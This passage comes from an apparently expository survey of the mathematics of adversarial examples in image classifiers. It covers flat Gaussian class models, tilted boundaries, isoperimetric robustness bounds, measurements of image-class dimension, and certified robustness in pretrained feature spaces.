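A more recent theorem gives the exact probability that such a defect can be exploited. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's prediction but not the score that determines the true label. Let the inputs come from a Gaussian centred at zero with covariance Σ, let the true score be linear, and let w be the classifier's weights. If w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to the true weights, then a consistent ℓ2 attack of size ε exists with probability

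2Φ(ε‖w⊥‖ / √(wᵀΣw)) − 1.

The covariance appears only in the denominator, which is the standard deviation of the classifier's score. A large weight on a flat direction therefore increases the numerator and barely affects the denominator. If the true label depends on A alone and the classifier's weights on A and B are 1 and 10, an attack of size 0.1 exists for 68% of inputs. If B had a standard deviation of 1, such an attack would exist for 8% of inputs.

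If the classifier's weights match the true ones, w⊥ is zero and no consistent attack exists at any budget, even when the true weights are (1, 500). With those weights, a shift of 0.052 on B produces a real change of class if the correct label is the more probable one, but an adversarial example if the correct label is the one a person would give.

These results show that a fragile classifier can be as accurate as a robust one, and Tanay and colleagues confirmed this by tilting trained classifiers. The house-number network lost no accuracy when tilted. They also tilted a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s along the flattest principal component, and its error rate was 2.0% at every tilt they tried. But they chose these tilts deliberately, which leaves open why ordinary training would produce one.

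### How training leaves a tilt

Tanay and Griffin's explanation is overfitting. In one test they made 100 × 100 pixel images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black for one class and white for the other. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than chance. A support vector machine (a linear classifier that keeps the boundary as far from the training images as it can) stayed close to the line between the class means when it was allowed some training errors. When they required it to fit every training image, it did so by tilting strongly, and barely visible noise could then fool it. For handwritten 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation, which penalises large weights, increased the tilt from about 4° to 83°.

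Adversarial examples can also arise without overfitting. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that lies exactly in a flat subspace. Gradient descent changes a hidden neuron's weights only by adding multiples of the training images. If no training image has any component along some direction, the weights along that direction keep their random initial values. The network's response to changes in that direction therefore depends on those random values, and training doesn't correct it.

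They proved that this leftover response is large. Suppose the input has d dimensions, the data leaves ℓ of them unused, and k of the m hidden neurons are active for a given input. With probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16), the gradient of the output along the unused directions has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)). With half the neurons active and nearly all directions unused, this bound is about 0.5. Under further conditions, a short step along a single direction, the same for every input, flips the prediction. If each coordinate is about 1 in size, images have length about √d, while the step needed for images near the boundary grows only as a power of log d.

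The proof of the result on flipped predictions requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden neurons for images of CIFAR-10 size. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their proof method. The result on gradients does not have this restriction.

The diagnosis also suggests that it would help to start from smaller random weights, or to penalise large weights during training, which shrinks the unused ones a little at every step. Melamed and colleagues tried smaller initial weights in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. An attacker then needed larger changes to fool the network, but the smaller weights made almost no difference when the changes stayed within the 32 components.

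Photographs vary at least slightly in every direction, so training adjusts all the weights, but some very slowly. In a linear model, gradient descent corrects a weight at a rate proportional to the mean square of its coordinate, so in the two-coordinate example it would correct the weight on B thousands of times more slowly than the weight on A. If training stops early, a network could keep much of its accidental tilt. Melamed and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to data on curved surfaces.

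### When the flat direction is informative

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to informative flat directions instead. They argue that networks learn features such as B, which predict the class well but can flip under a small change. Besides running experiments on trained networks, they prove theorems about two Gaussians with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ.

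The theorems compare two distances. The attacker's budget is set in ℓ2 distance, which treats all directions alike, while the most accurate classifier uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in standard deviations. A shift of 0.05 on B is short in ℓ2 but five standard deviations long in Mahalanobis distance. Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to this mismatch.

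To quantify it, they use a loss that is high when an image is improbable for its class. The attacker moves the image to raise the loss but pays a price that grows with the square of the distance moved, at a rate C. Along a direction with variance s, the best attack multiplies the image's offset from the mean by Cs/(Cs − 1), so the loss rises in proportion to

(Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1.

With C = 20,000, this is 3 for B and 0.0001 for A. In a round Gaussian with the same total variance, it would be 0.0002 for both. Ilyas and colleagues prove that for a fixed total variance, the sum over all directions is smallest when the Gaussian is round.

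This formula does not include the class means, so it gives the two-coordinate example the same vulnerability whether or not B is informative. Yet the most accurate classifier is robust when B is uninformative, with weights (1, 0), and fragile when B is informative, with weights (1, 500). The theorem measures how easily an attacker can make an image improbable for its own class, which changes the label only if the classifier gives weight to B.

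Their next theorem describes what training against attacks does in this model. For small budgets, it leaves the estimated means unchanged and replaces the covariance Σ with

½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where λ falls as the budget grows. This adds between 1/λ and 2/λ to the variance in every direction, which is a large relative change only for flat directions. With 1/λ = 0.01 in the example with informative B, the variance of A goes from 1 to 1.02 and that of B from 0.0001 to 0.011. The weights change from (1, 500) to about (1, 4.6). The distance from a class mean to the boundary grows from 0.052 to 0.26, and clean accuracy falls from almost 100% to 89%.

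That loss of accuracy is unavoidable for this pair of Gaussians but not for every dataset, as Ilyas and colleagues note. They describe a similar problem in which one boundary is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard training still finds a fragile boundary, and only robust training finds the good one.

For Gaussians with a shared covariance, accuracy and robustness are compatible exactly when the class means differ only along directions that share one variance. In that case, Kumano's best weights against an ℓ2 attacker, (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, point in the same direction as the most accurate weights, Σ⁻¹μ. This holds for every pair of round Gaussians and for the flat example with uninformative B. If the means differ along directions with two or more distinct variances, the most robust weights are less accurate. Kumano proved that a linear transformer (a simplified version of the networks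 behind language models) trained without attacks then falls short of the best robust accuracy by a fixed amount, however much data it is trained on.

The conflict can be mild even when almost every direction is flat. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, each image starts as k hidden numbers, which follow a round Gaussian for each class, and a matrix W turns them into d pixel values. A fixed increasing function may then act on each pixel. The main theorem shows that, for ℓ2 attacks, the share of images that the most accurate classifier labels correctly until an attacker changes them tends to zero if ε becomes small compared with the smallest nonzero singular value of W. This singular value is the smallest factor by which W stretches any hidden direction.

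Suppose, for instance, that every pixel has variance 1 within a class and that W stretches all the hidden directions equally, by √(d/k). With 3,072 pixels and ten hidden numbers, the stretch is 17.5, so an ℓ2 change of length 1 can move the hidden numbers by only 0.057. If each class mean is at distance 1 from the origin of the hidden space, such a change can reduce accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%. With 3,072 hidden numbers, it could reduce accuracy to 50%. The classes with ten hidden numbers are perfectly flat in 3,062 directions, but their most accurate classifier is robust because the means differ only along wide directions. If W barely stretched one of the ten hidden directions, that direction could act as informative B.

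The benefit depends on how one measures the attack. For ℓ∞ attacks, the theorem compares ε√d with the smallest singular value, so with equal stretching it requires ε√k to be small. The number of pixels, d, cancels, so adding pixels doesn't help against a fixed change per pixel. Some classifiers also gain nothing from the structure, such as one that uses only the first pixel, which stays vulnerable to a share of attacks that does not shrink as d grows. However, adversarial training of a linear classifier can achieve the same vanishing vulnerability without any knowledge of W.

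### Classes that are flat in different directions

In most of the results so far, the two classes have the same covariance. Richardson and Weiss studied the most accurate classifier when the covariances differ, and concluded that the difference in flatness between classes makes this classifier fragile, not flatness itself.

Their theorem about equal flatness concerns two classes with covariance AAᵀ + σ²I, where σ is the same for both and their matrices A have the same singular values. When σ is small, each class lies close to a flat sheet, which may be a line, a plane or higher-dimensional. Let g be the smallest distance between the two sheets. As σ shrinks to zero, almost every image lies at least g/2 from the boundary of the most accurate classifier, whatever the dimension of the images.

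The proof takes three steps:

1. The logarithm of an image's density under a class contains its squared distance to the sheet, divided by 2σ² and with a minus sign. Since the singular values match, the normalising constants of the two classes cancel.
2. When σ is tiny, the squared distances outweigh everything else, so the classifier chooses the nearer sheet.
3. An image of the first class is almost on its own sheet and at least g from the other. After a change shorter than g/2, it is still nearer to its own.

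The argument extends to mixtures of flat Gaussians if, at each image, one component of each class accounts for nearly all of that class's density, and the same component still does after any change to the image shorter than g/2.

This guarantee weakens as the gap between the classes narrows. In the example with informative B, the classes lie along two parallel lines 0.1 apart, with the same σ. The theorem applies to this example and, in the limit of small σ, guarantees robustness to any shift below 0.05, which is almost exactly where the classifier fails. Ilyas and colleagues would therefore call the example vulnerable, although it is robust under Richardson and Weiss's theorem. The distance is the same in both theories, and the only difference is what it is compared with. Richardson and Weiss remark that low-dimensional sheets in a high-dimensional space almost never intersect, but this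 does not tell us how far apart the sheets of two image classes are.

The outcome is different when one class is much flatter than the other. Richardson and Weiss proved that if the variance of one class along its flattest direction shrinks to zero, while the other class has some variance in every direction, then almost every image of the flatter class comes arbitrarily close to the boundary. This holds regardless of the distance between the class means.

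To see why, keep one class as it was, with standard deviations of 1 on A and 0.01 on B, and centre it at the origin. Let the other class be round, with standard deviation 1 and its centre ten units away along A. From the centre of the flat class, the boundary is 5.5 away along A but only 0.10 away along B. A point just past the boundary along B is more than ten standard deviations from the centre of the flat class, so improbable under that class that the distant round class becomes the better guess. If the flat class had a standard deviation of 0.001 on B, a shift of 0.011 would be enough. The effect is one-sided, since the centre of the round class is still 4.5 from the boundary.

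For mixtures, it is enough for each component of one class to have a component in the other class that is broad in this sense. A single broad component can therefore make the whole of the other class vulnerable. Richardson and Weiss conclude that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for vulnerability. The example with a flat class and a round class has only two dimensions, while two well-separated round Gaussians have a robust optimal classifier in any number of dimensions.

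*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* provides a formula for individual images that covers both equal and unequal flatness. For the nearest-ellipsoid classifier, let m be the margin between the best and second-best class scores at an image, and let c be the largest difference, over the rival classes, between the vectors Σ⁻¹(x − μ) for the winning class and for the rival. Let L be the largest amount by which 1/variance is greater for the winning class than for a rival in any direction, or zero if it never is. No ℓ2 change shorter than

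m / (c + √(c² + Lm))

can alter the prediction. With equal covariances, L is zero and the radius is m/(2c). For the informative-B example, this gives 0.052 at a class mean, the exact distance. For the flat class beside the round one, L is 9,999 and the radius at the centre of the flat class is 0.104, within about 1% of the true distance.

The paper also gives a condition for a robust classifier to exist. An attack of size ε enters this condition as 2ε divided by the standard deviation along the flattest direction. However, the paper's chi-squared formula for the overlap between classes is exact only when their covariances are equal, so the result adds little about classes that differ in flatness.

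### Classes that are not Gaussian

Richardson and Weiss tested whether these conclusions need the Gaussian shape, using discrete features such as the brightness of an image at various scales, rounded to 256 levels. Suppose that one feature almost always has the same value in one class, while every combination of features has some probability in the other class. Changing that feature by one level makes the image almost impossible in the first class but not in the second. The most accurate classifier then changes its answer, so almost every image of the first class is one level away from the boundary.

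The argument depends on one class varying more freely than the other and does not assume Gaussian distributions. But it relies on a limit in which the feature becomes perfectly constant. Without the limit, Richardson and Weiss require the probability of the changed value in the first class to be much smaller than the smallest probability in the second class's table. For a whole image with 3,072 features and 256 levels, that smallest probability cannot exceed 256⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁷³⁹⁸. Although the condition is sufficient but not necessary, it shows how far the proof is from covering real photographs. Their illustration uses two features with 100 levels each.

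The paper on pretrained latent spaces deals with a different misfit, in which a class is only approximately Gaussian. It applies the nearest-ellipsoid classifier to the internal representation that a pretrained network computes for each image. Its main theorem bounds the loss of certified accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier is both correct and provably stable. The bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and a Gaussian mixture, which measures how badly one approximates the other.

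A bound of this kind holds because two distributions with a small divergence assign similar probabilities to every event. By Pinsker's inequality, for example, a divergence of 0.02 limits the difference to ten percentage points. But the divergence adds up over independent coordinates. A misfit of 0.001 in each of 3,072 pixels makes a total of about 3, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful limit. So the guarantee is more useful for a compact representation than for raw pixels, and it would not help with a rough Gaussian model of photographs.

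### How close the errors must be

For round Gaussians, the isoperimetric inequality forces almost every image close to an error, whichever classifier made it. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended this inequality to Gaussians with any covariance Σ. With an error rate of α, their lower bound on the share of images within ε of an error has ‖Σ^½‖ in place of σ:

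Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/‖Σ^½‖).

For ℓ2 distances, ‖Σ^½‖ is the standard deviation along the widest direction. The flat directions do not appear in the formula at all.

This holds because any Gaussian is a stretched copy of the standard one. Multiplying a standard Gaussian vector by Σ^½ and adding the mean gives a Gaussian with covariance Σ, and no distance grows by more than a factor of ‖Σ^½‖. A ball of radius ε around an image therefore covers at least a ball of radius ε/‖Σ^½‖ in the standard copy, where the inequality for the standard Gaussian applies. For ℓ2 distances, Prescott and colleagues show that the bound is attainable. A classifier does best to put all its errors at one extreme of the direction of greatest variance, because most images are then as far as possible from an error.

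This makes the limit on robustness much weaker for a flat class than for a round one with the same total variance. The round class with a standard deviation of 0.2 per coordinate, where a 1% error rate puts half the images within 0.47 of an error, has a total variance of about 123. If that variance were spread equally over ten directions, in line with the participation ratio of about 10 that Salvatore and colleagues estimated, the standard deviation along each would be 3.5. At the same error rate, half the images could then be 8.2 or more from any error. For perturbations of the usual CIFAR-10 length of 1.74, the inequality implies that practically every image of the round class is within reach of an error, but only that at least 3.4% of the flat class is.

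Gilmer and colleagues had suspected that unequal variances would still give a strong bound if enough directions were wide. But in the formula, the number of wide directions makes no difference, and a single very wide one weakens the bound for everything else.

The same inequality covers ℓ∞ attacks, with ‖Σ^½‖ now equal to the largest sum of absolute values in any row of Σ^½, but it can be far from tight. If all 3,072 pixels rise and fall almost exactly together, the row sum is about 55 times σ, the standard deviation of one pixel. Such a class varies almost entirely along a single line, and an attacker who changes every pixel by ε moves an image along it by about ε/σ standard deviations, 55 times the distance used in the inequality. Prescott and colleagues note that it is generally hard to tell whether their bound is attainable outside special cases.

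Even where the bound is tight, it limits how far images can be from an error under the best classifier and does not predict how a particular classifier behaves. In the two-coordinate example, if a classifier errs on the most extreme 1% of a class along A, the average image is 2.33 from the nearest error. A classifier that errs on the most extreme 1% along B has the same error rate, but the average image is 0.023 from the nearest error.

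## Measurements of how flat and how Gaussian image classes are

The theorems for flat classes assume that each class varies widely in a few directions and little in many others, and most also assume that the classes are Gaussian. Measurements of real photographs support the flatness assumption well but the Gaussian assumption much less, at least in pixel coordinates.

### How many directions matter

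Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of natural image classes using the participation ratio and the nearest-neighbour dimension. The participation ratio depends only on the covariance matrix. The nearest-neighbour dimension estimates how many independent ways an image can change while staying in its class, even if the class is curved.

The nearest-neighbour method uses the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like r to the power d, so the second neighbour is more than t times as far away as the first with probability t⁻ᵈ. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far as the first, while in 20 dimensions it is only about 3.5% farther. The researchers computed this ratio for every image in a class and chose the d that best fits the ratios.

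| Images | Coordinates | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Scenes such as bedrooms, from the LSUN collection | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| ImageNet classes | 150,528 | about 20 | not estimated |

The nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension is too low unless the number of images grows exponentially with the dimension. Salvatore and colleagues consider their samples of natural images large enough. But CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, and a grid with just two images along each of 20 dimensions would need about a million, so the true dimension may be higher. It would have to be far higher to approach 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image.

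A low participation ratio means that a few directions hold much of the variance, but the class may still vary considerably in all the others. Suppose that one direction holds 30% of the variance of a CIFAR-10 class and the other 70% is spread evenly over the remaining 3,071 directions. The participation ratio is then about 11, close to the measured value, yet the class has no flat directions. If the average pixel has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation along each of those 3,071 directions is 0.17.

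The participation ratio limits how wide the widest direction can be, and the bound of Prescott and colleagues depends only on that direction. At a participation ratio of 10, the widest direction must hold between 10% and 32% of the variance. For a class with the same total variance as before, about 123, its standard deviation is therefore between 3.5 and 6.2. With a 1% error rate, half the images could then be as far as 8.2 to 14.5 from any error, depending on the width of that direction. The earlier figure of 8.2 is the low end of this range because it assumed ten equally wide directions.

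Curvature tends to make the participation ratio larger than the nearest-neighbour dimension. For example, pictures of a thin bright line that can stand in any of 32 columns vary in only one way, the line's position, but their participation ratio is 31. The set is curved, since the average of two such pictures shows two faint lines instead of one line in between. In the image classes, the participation ratio is smaller, about half the nearest-neighbour dimension. This is expected if images can change in many ways and a few of these account for most of the variance, but it does not rule out curvature.

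### How narrow the flat directions are

Salvatore and colleagues plotted all the eigenvalues for the natural images in each CIFAR-10 class. They found a broad spread, with a long tail of flat directions whose eigenvalues fall below one millionth, which corresponds to a standard deviation below 0.001.

An attacker with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can move an image an ℓ2 distance of 1.23 along a direction that looks like a regular wave across the picture. If the standard deviation along that direction is 0.001, this is more than 1,200 standard deviations. The 0.001 estimate is probably too small, because 5,000 images are few for 3,072 directions, and the smallest eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix are lower than the true ones. For a round Gaussian, the smallest eigenvalue would be about 5% of its true value. If the same correction applied here, the attacker's step would still be more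 than 250 standard deviations.

Variance declines gradually from the wide directions to the flat ones. In the power spectrum of natural images, a wave with k cycles across the picture has a variance roughly proportional to 1/k², a pattern that Salvatore and colleagues confirmed on CIFAR-10. If the three colour values of a pixel rise and fall together, overall brightness holds 30% of the variance, and the waves share the rest according to this law, then the participation ratio is 10.3. Under these assumptions, the attacker's 1.23 is only 0.6 standard deviations along a wave with one cycle, but about ten standard deviations along a wave with 16 cycles, the finest that a 32 × 32 image can hold.

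Even with this simple spectrum, the image class is flat along the finest grey patterns compared with the perturbation budget. In the directions with eigenvalues below one millionth, the class is more than a hundred times narrower than it is along those patterns. Fine differences between the colours are plausible candidates for these directions, since they vary much less than brightness.

### Boxes around image classes

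The participation ratio hardly registers the flat directions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used a measure that depends almost entirely on them. For each class, they found the principal components and drew a box aligned with them, just large enough to hold every image of the class. The volume of the box is the product of its sides. With n coordinates, the shrinkage rate is

λ = −ln(volume) / n.

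λ is minus the average logarithm of the sides, so e^(−λ) is their geometric mean. Every direction has equal weight in the average, so the ten widest of 3,072 together have only 0.3% of the weight. The class is localised if λ stays above some positive number as n grows.

The method was applied to photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed) and of 30 kinds of dishes (Food-30), and to pictures made by ten AI image generators (ResynthDB), where the task is to tell which generator made each picture. All images were reduced to several sizes, so that the number of coordinates changed while the content stayed the same.

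| Collection | Average λ of a class, 32 × 32 | Average λ of a class, 96 × 96 | λ of the whole collection, 96 × 96 | Typical side of a class box, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 2.31 | 0.05 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 1.86 | 0.10 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 2.46 | 0.07 |

These values make the bound of Shafahi and colleagues useless for such classes, because it is then informative only for attacks with a mean squared error above about λ/π. For VegSeed this threshold is 0.25 at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.93 at 96 × 96. Two images of random noise differ by a mean squared error of 0.17, and the largest possible difference, between a black image and a white one, is 1. The attacks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran on trained networks typically needed a mean squared error between one millionth and one ten-thousandth.

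A serious weakness of the method is that the datasets have too few images per class. A 96 × 96 pixel image has 27,648 coordinates, and a box has zero volume unless the class has more images than coordinates. VegSeed has 300 images per class, Food-30 has 500, and most ResynthDB classes have 1,100. The researchers therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the real class.

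The 300 original photographs in a VegSeed class vary along at most 299 directions. At 96 × 96 pixels, all the measured variation along the other 99% or so of directions comes from the altered copies. Thirty thousand different photographs of the same seed would probably vary more along these directions than copies of 300 photographs do, so λ is probably too high.

The growth of λ with resolution is doubtful for two further reasons:

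- With 30,000 images and 27,648 coordinates, the principal components adapt to the sample, and the narrowest ones are narrow partly by chance. For independent images from a Gaussian of any shape, this raises λ by about 0.39 at 96 × 96 pixels, compared with 0.03 at 32 × 32.
- If images followed the 1/k² law exactly, λ would not grow with resolution at all. A larger image has room for finer waves, which have less variance, but it also has more pixels, which increases the ℓ2 size of every wave. The two effects cancel.

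Some of the growth could still be real, because many photographs are smoother at fine scales than the law predicts. But the table is not enough to show that image classes shrink faster than exponentially, a possibility that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues raise.

Their conclusion about the bound is much safer. It would fail at a change of 8/255 in every coordinate only if the smallest class average in the table, 0.80, were more than 250 times too large.

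A high λ also doesn't show that a class has few dimensions. A cube with sides of 0.1 has a λ of 2.3, about the same as Food-30 at 96 × 96 pixels, but it is equally wide in every direction. A high λ doesn't show that classes are separate either, since two classes could fill the same cube. Most of the shrinkage is common to all the images in a collection. The box around all of ResynthDB has a λ of 2.46, compared with 2.70 for an average class, so the sides of a class box are typically only about a fifth shorter than those of the box around the whole collection. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether real classes are also separated.

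### Heavy tails

A class of photographs and the Gaussian fitted to it have the same covariance matrix, power spectrum and participation ratio, so these measurements cannot show whether the class is Gaussian. An image drawn from a Gaussian with a 1/k² spectrum looks like a cloudy texture. It has no edges or objects, because an edge requires many waves to line up at the same place, and the waves in the Gaussian are independent.

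Edges give the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels a heavy-tailed distribution. Most differences are close to zero, but those at edges can be large. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.02 in the 90% of places that are smooth and 0.2 in the 10% that contain an edge. The overall standard deviation is then 0.066, and about 1% of the differences are more than five standard deviations from zero, compared with fewer than one in a million for a Gaussian.

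At five standard deviations, the true density in the example is more than 2,000 times that of the fitted Gaussian. A classifier built on the Gaussian would treat a contrast that large as overwhelming evidence against the class, although an ordinary edge could have caused it. Heavy tails therefore weaken arguments in which a small step along a flat direction makes an image almost impossible for its class, such as Richardson and Weiss's theorem on classes of unequal flatness.

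The textbook *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) makes the same objection to factor analysers, the flat Gaussians from which the mixture models are built. Under a single factor analyser, images are normally distributed, which the book calls "fatal for modeling natural images". It adds that a mixture of Gaussians can approximate any distribution, but that natural images would require very many of them.

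### What mixtures of flat Gaussians capture

Gaussian mixtures first worked well on small image patches. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) reports that they represent patches of natural images well and give very good results in restoring damaged pictures. They still miss some structure, even in small patches. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) trained a two-layer mixture on two million 8 × 8 pixel patches. On new patches, it improved on the best existing Gaussian mixture by about 2 nats, so a typical patch was about seven times as probable under the two-layer model. A one-layer mixture with five times as many parameters did not match this gain.

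Richardson and Weiss (2018), in *On GANs and GMMs*, extended Gaussian mixtures from patches to whole images. For 64 × 64 colour pictures of faces, a flat Gaussian with ten wide directions and a separate noise level for each pixel value needs about 150,000 parameters, compared with about 75 million for a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. The computation grows linearly with the number of pixels. Their model of faces had 1,000 such flat Gaussians. Their model of MNIST had 256, each with four wide directions.

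Moving a mean face along one of the fitted Gaussian's high-variance directions changes the lighting, the hair or the glasses, and the result still looks like a face. For MNIST, each Gaussian usually represents one digit written in one style. A digit class therefore has several clusters, which a single Gaussian would blur together.

To test whether the mixture gets the proportions of the data right, Richardson and Weiss sorted the training images into bins of similar pictures and compared how many training images and how many generated images fell into each bin. If two sets come from the same distribution, about 5% of the bins should differ significantly by chance. With 200 bins of faces, the figures were:

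- 7% for real faces held out of training,
- 12% for the mixture,
- 32% for the best generative adversarial network,
- 66% to 85% for the three other adversarial networks.

On house numbers from SVHN, 23% of the bins differed for the mixture, against 74% and 83% for two adversarial networks.

However, the mixture's images are blurred. Richardson and Weiss measured sharpness as the logarithm of the share of an image's energy that remains after subtracting a blurred copy. Real faces scored −3.4 and faces from the mixture scored −5.4. If the logarithm is natural, the mixture's faces have about a seventh of the share of fine detail that real faces have. Using 20 times as many Gaussians raised the score to −4.0, but that model clearly overfitted the training images.

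The mixture can score well on the bins despite its blur because the bins group images by pixel distance, which depends mostly on wide directions such as pose, background and skin tone. Fine detail contributes little to this distance. But small perturbations can use fine patterns, so the mixture is least accurate in the part of the distribution that matters most for adversarial examples.

Flat pieces can produce sharp images. Richardson and Weiss also trained a mixture with the method used for adversarial networks, in which a second network tries to tell generated images from real ones. Its images were nearly as sharp as real ones, with a sharpness score of −3.8, but it neglected some kinds of faces and gave the data a far lower probability. No model in this comparison that used only flat Gaussians got both the proportions of different kinds of faces and the detail right.

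The evidence also comes from easy datasets, in which the faces were aligned and cropped and the digits were centred. Richardson and Weiss found that fairly few Gaussians were enough for these datasets, but they caution that this need not be true of every dataset, and they did not fit the mixture to CIFAR-10. In their later work on adversarial examples, they accept that the samples are somewhat blurred but argue that many real tasks, such as recognising faces in surveillance video, also involve blurry images.

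### Networks trained on Gaussian copies

A Gaussian could describe a class poorly and still contain everything that a classifier uses. The experiment by Refinetti and colleagues described earlier tests this. A network trained on Gaussian copies of CIFAR-10 classes matched an identical network trained on real images for about 50 steps. The full training took about 78,000 steps (200 passes through the data), so the Gaussian description was sufficient for less than a thousandth of it. With copies made by generative adversarial networks, the match lasted about 1,000 steps.

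Refinetti and colleagues made their Gaussian copies cruder than necessary by fitting each colour channel separately, so the copies do not reproduce how the colours vary together. They also clipped pixel values to the permitted range, which slightly changes the mean and covariance. A Gaussian fitted to all 3,072 coordinates together might substitute for the real images for more than 50 training steps, though its samples would still have no edges.

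The stages of learning correspond closely to the models of a class used in theories of adversarial examples. Refinetti and colleagues worked out these stages for a single artificial neuron trained on data from two rectangles that a line parallel to the first axis can separate perfectly.

1. At first the neuron's weights point along the difference between the class means. This is the best classifier for two round Gaussians.
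2. The weights then turn towards Σ⁻¹μ, the best classifier for two flat Gaussians with a shared covariance.
3. Finally, the fourth-order statistics of the data, which are not determined by the mean and covariance, pull the weights towards the perfect boundary.

The second stage is not perfect because Gaussians overlap when they have the same means and covariances as the rectangles. The rectangles have sharp edges that leave a gap between them. The same neuron stopped at the second stage when it was trained on the Gaussian copies.

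Larger networks showed the same order, including convolutional networks, a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) and a network pretrained on ImageNet. A simple network with one hidden layer was more accurate on real images after training on Gaussian copies than after training on the more realistic-looking copies from generative adversarial networks. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that an exact mean and covariance matter more for such a network than approximate fine structure. But even LeNet, a small convolutional network, was more accurate after training on the copies from generative adversarial networks.

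They also tested whether several Gaussians per class help. They merged the ten classes into two groups, roughly animals and vehicles, and made one set of copies with a single Gaussian per group and another with five. Training on either set matched training on the real data for the same number of steps, but the set with five Gaussians per group gave better accuracy at the end of training. The clusters therefore carried useful information, but the network was using something else when it first departed from the simple Gaussian model.

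These results bear on Gaussian universality, the principle that a network's test error on realistic data can equal its error on a well-chosen Gaussian model. Researchers have used the principle to analyse kernel methods, networks with a fixed random first layer, and some two-layer networks. Refinetti and colleagues conjecture that the principle always holds early in training and fails once structure beyond the covariance begins to improve the classifier. For their single neuron, the Gaussian theory predicted the test error accurately at first and then diverged from it.

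No natural next step exists between a Gaussian and a full model of the data. By a known theorem, a distribution has either no nonzero cumulants (the quantities that describe its shape) above the second order or infinitely many. A model that adds third-order statistics to the mean and covariance of an image class must therefore have higher-order ones too. This is why the researchers used generative networks for their better copies.

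All of these comparisons concern clean accuracy. A network trained on Gaussian copies might have higher or lower robust accuracy than one trained on photographs, but Refinetti and colleagues did not attack either kind. Matching clean accuracy would not imply matching robustness, since the classifiers (1, 0) and (1, 10) in the two-coordinate example are almost equally accurate but differ tenfold in robustness.

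### Gaussian classes in learned features

A trained network turns an image into a list of features, and an image class may have a simpler shape in those features than in pixels. Refinetti and colleagues cite evidence for this from Fischer, René and colleagues, who found that Gaussian correlations dominate the processing in a network's inner layers, while the input layers are also sensitive to higher-order correlations.

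*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* builds a classifier on this idea, with one Gaussian per class in feature space. The features come from an image encoder that its makers had already trained to resist attacks, followed by a small additional network with 128 outputs. Despite the title, the Gaussian shape is not simply present in the pretrained features. The additional network learns with a loss that encourages it:

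- One term pushes each class towards its own low-dimensional subspace, at right angles to the others.
- Another term pushes the variance of each class to be equal in all directions.
- For ImageNet, a third term penalises the difference between each class and a round Gaussian.

The first two terms conflict, since a class that lies in a low-dimensional subspace cannot have equal variance in all 128 directions. The paper's plots show that the spread of each class drops quickly after the first few directions, which suggests that the classes are more flat than round.

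The paper then applies Mardia's test, which checks the skewness and kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) of data in many dimensions. It reports that all classes pass, with an average score of 0.027 for CIFAR-10 and 0.014 for ImageNet, and concludes that the classes conform to Gaussians. It does not define the score, state the threshold for passing, or give the number of images tested.

Neither obvious interpretation of the score, as a raw statistic or as a p-value, works. The scores can't be Mardia's raw skewness or kurtosis, which should be about 430 and 16,640 for 5,000 images drawn from a Gaussian in 128 dimensions. If they are p-values, the probabilities of seeing departures at least this large in Gaussian data, then their average of 0.027 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so at least some classes failed the test.

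Even with a clear score, passing Mardia's test would only mean that it had found no significant skewness or excess kurtosis. The test can easily miss both in a small sample, and a class with several clusters can have neither. The paper's guarantee depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real features and the fitted mixture, which the test does not measure.

The classifier performs well in the paper's experiments. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 90.1%, and it correctly classifies 78.2% of images with a certificate against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the best of four earlier methods. For changes of up to 1.0, it certifies 40.5%, about one point more than the best earlier method. On ImageNet, it certifies 45.7% of images for changes of up to 1.0, compared with 67.0% for a much slower method based on diffusion models.

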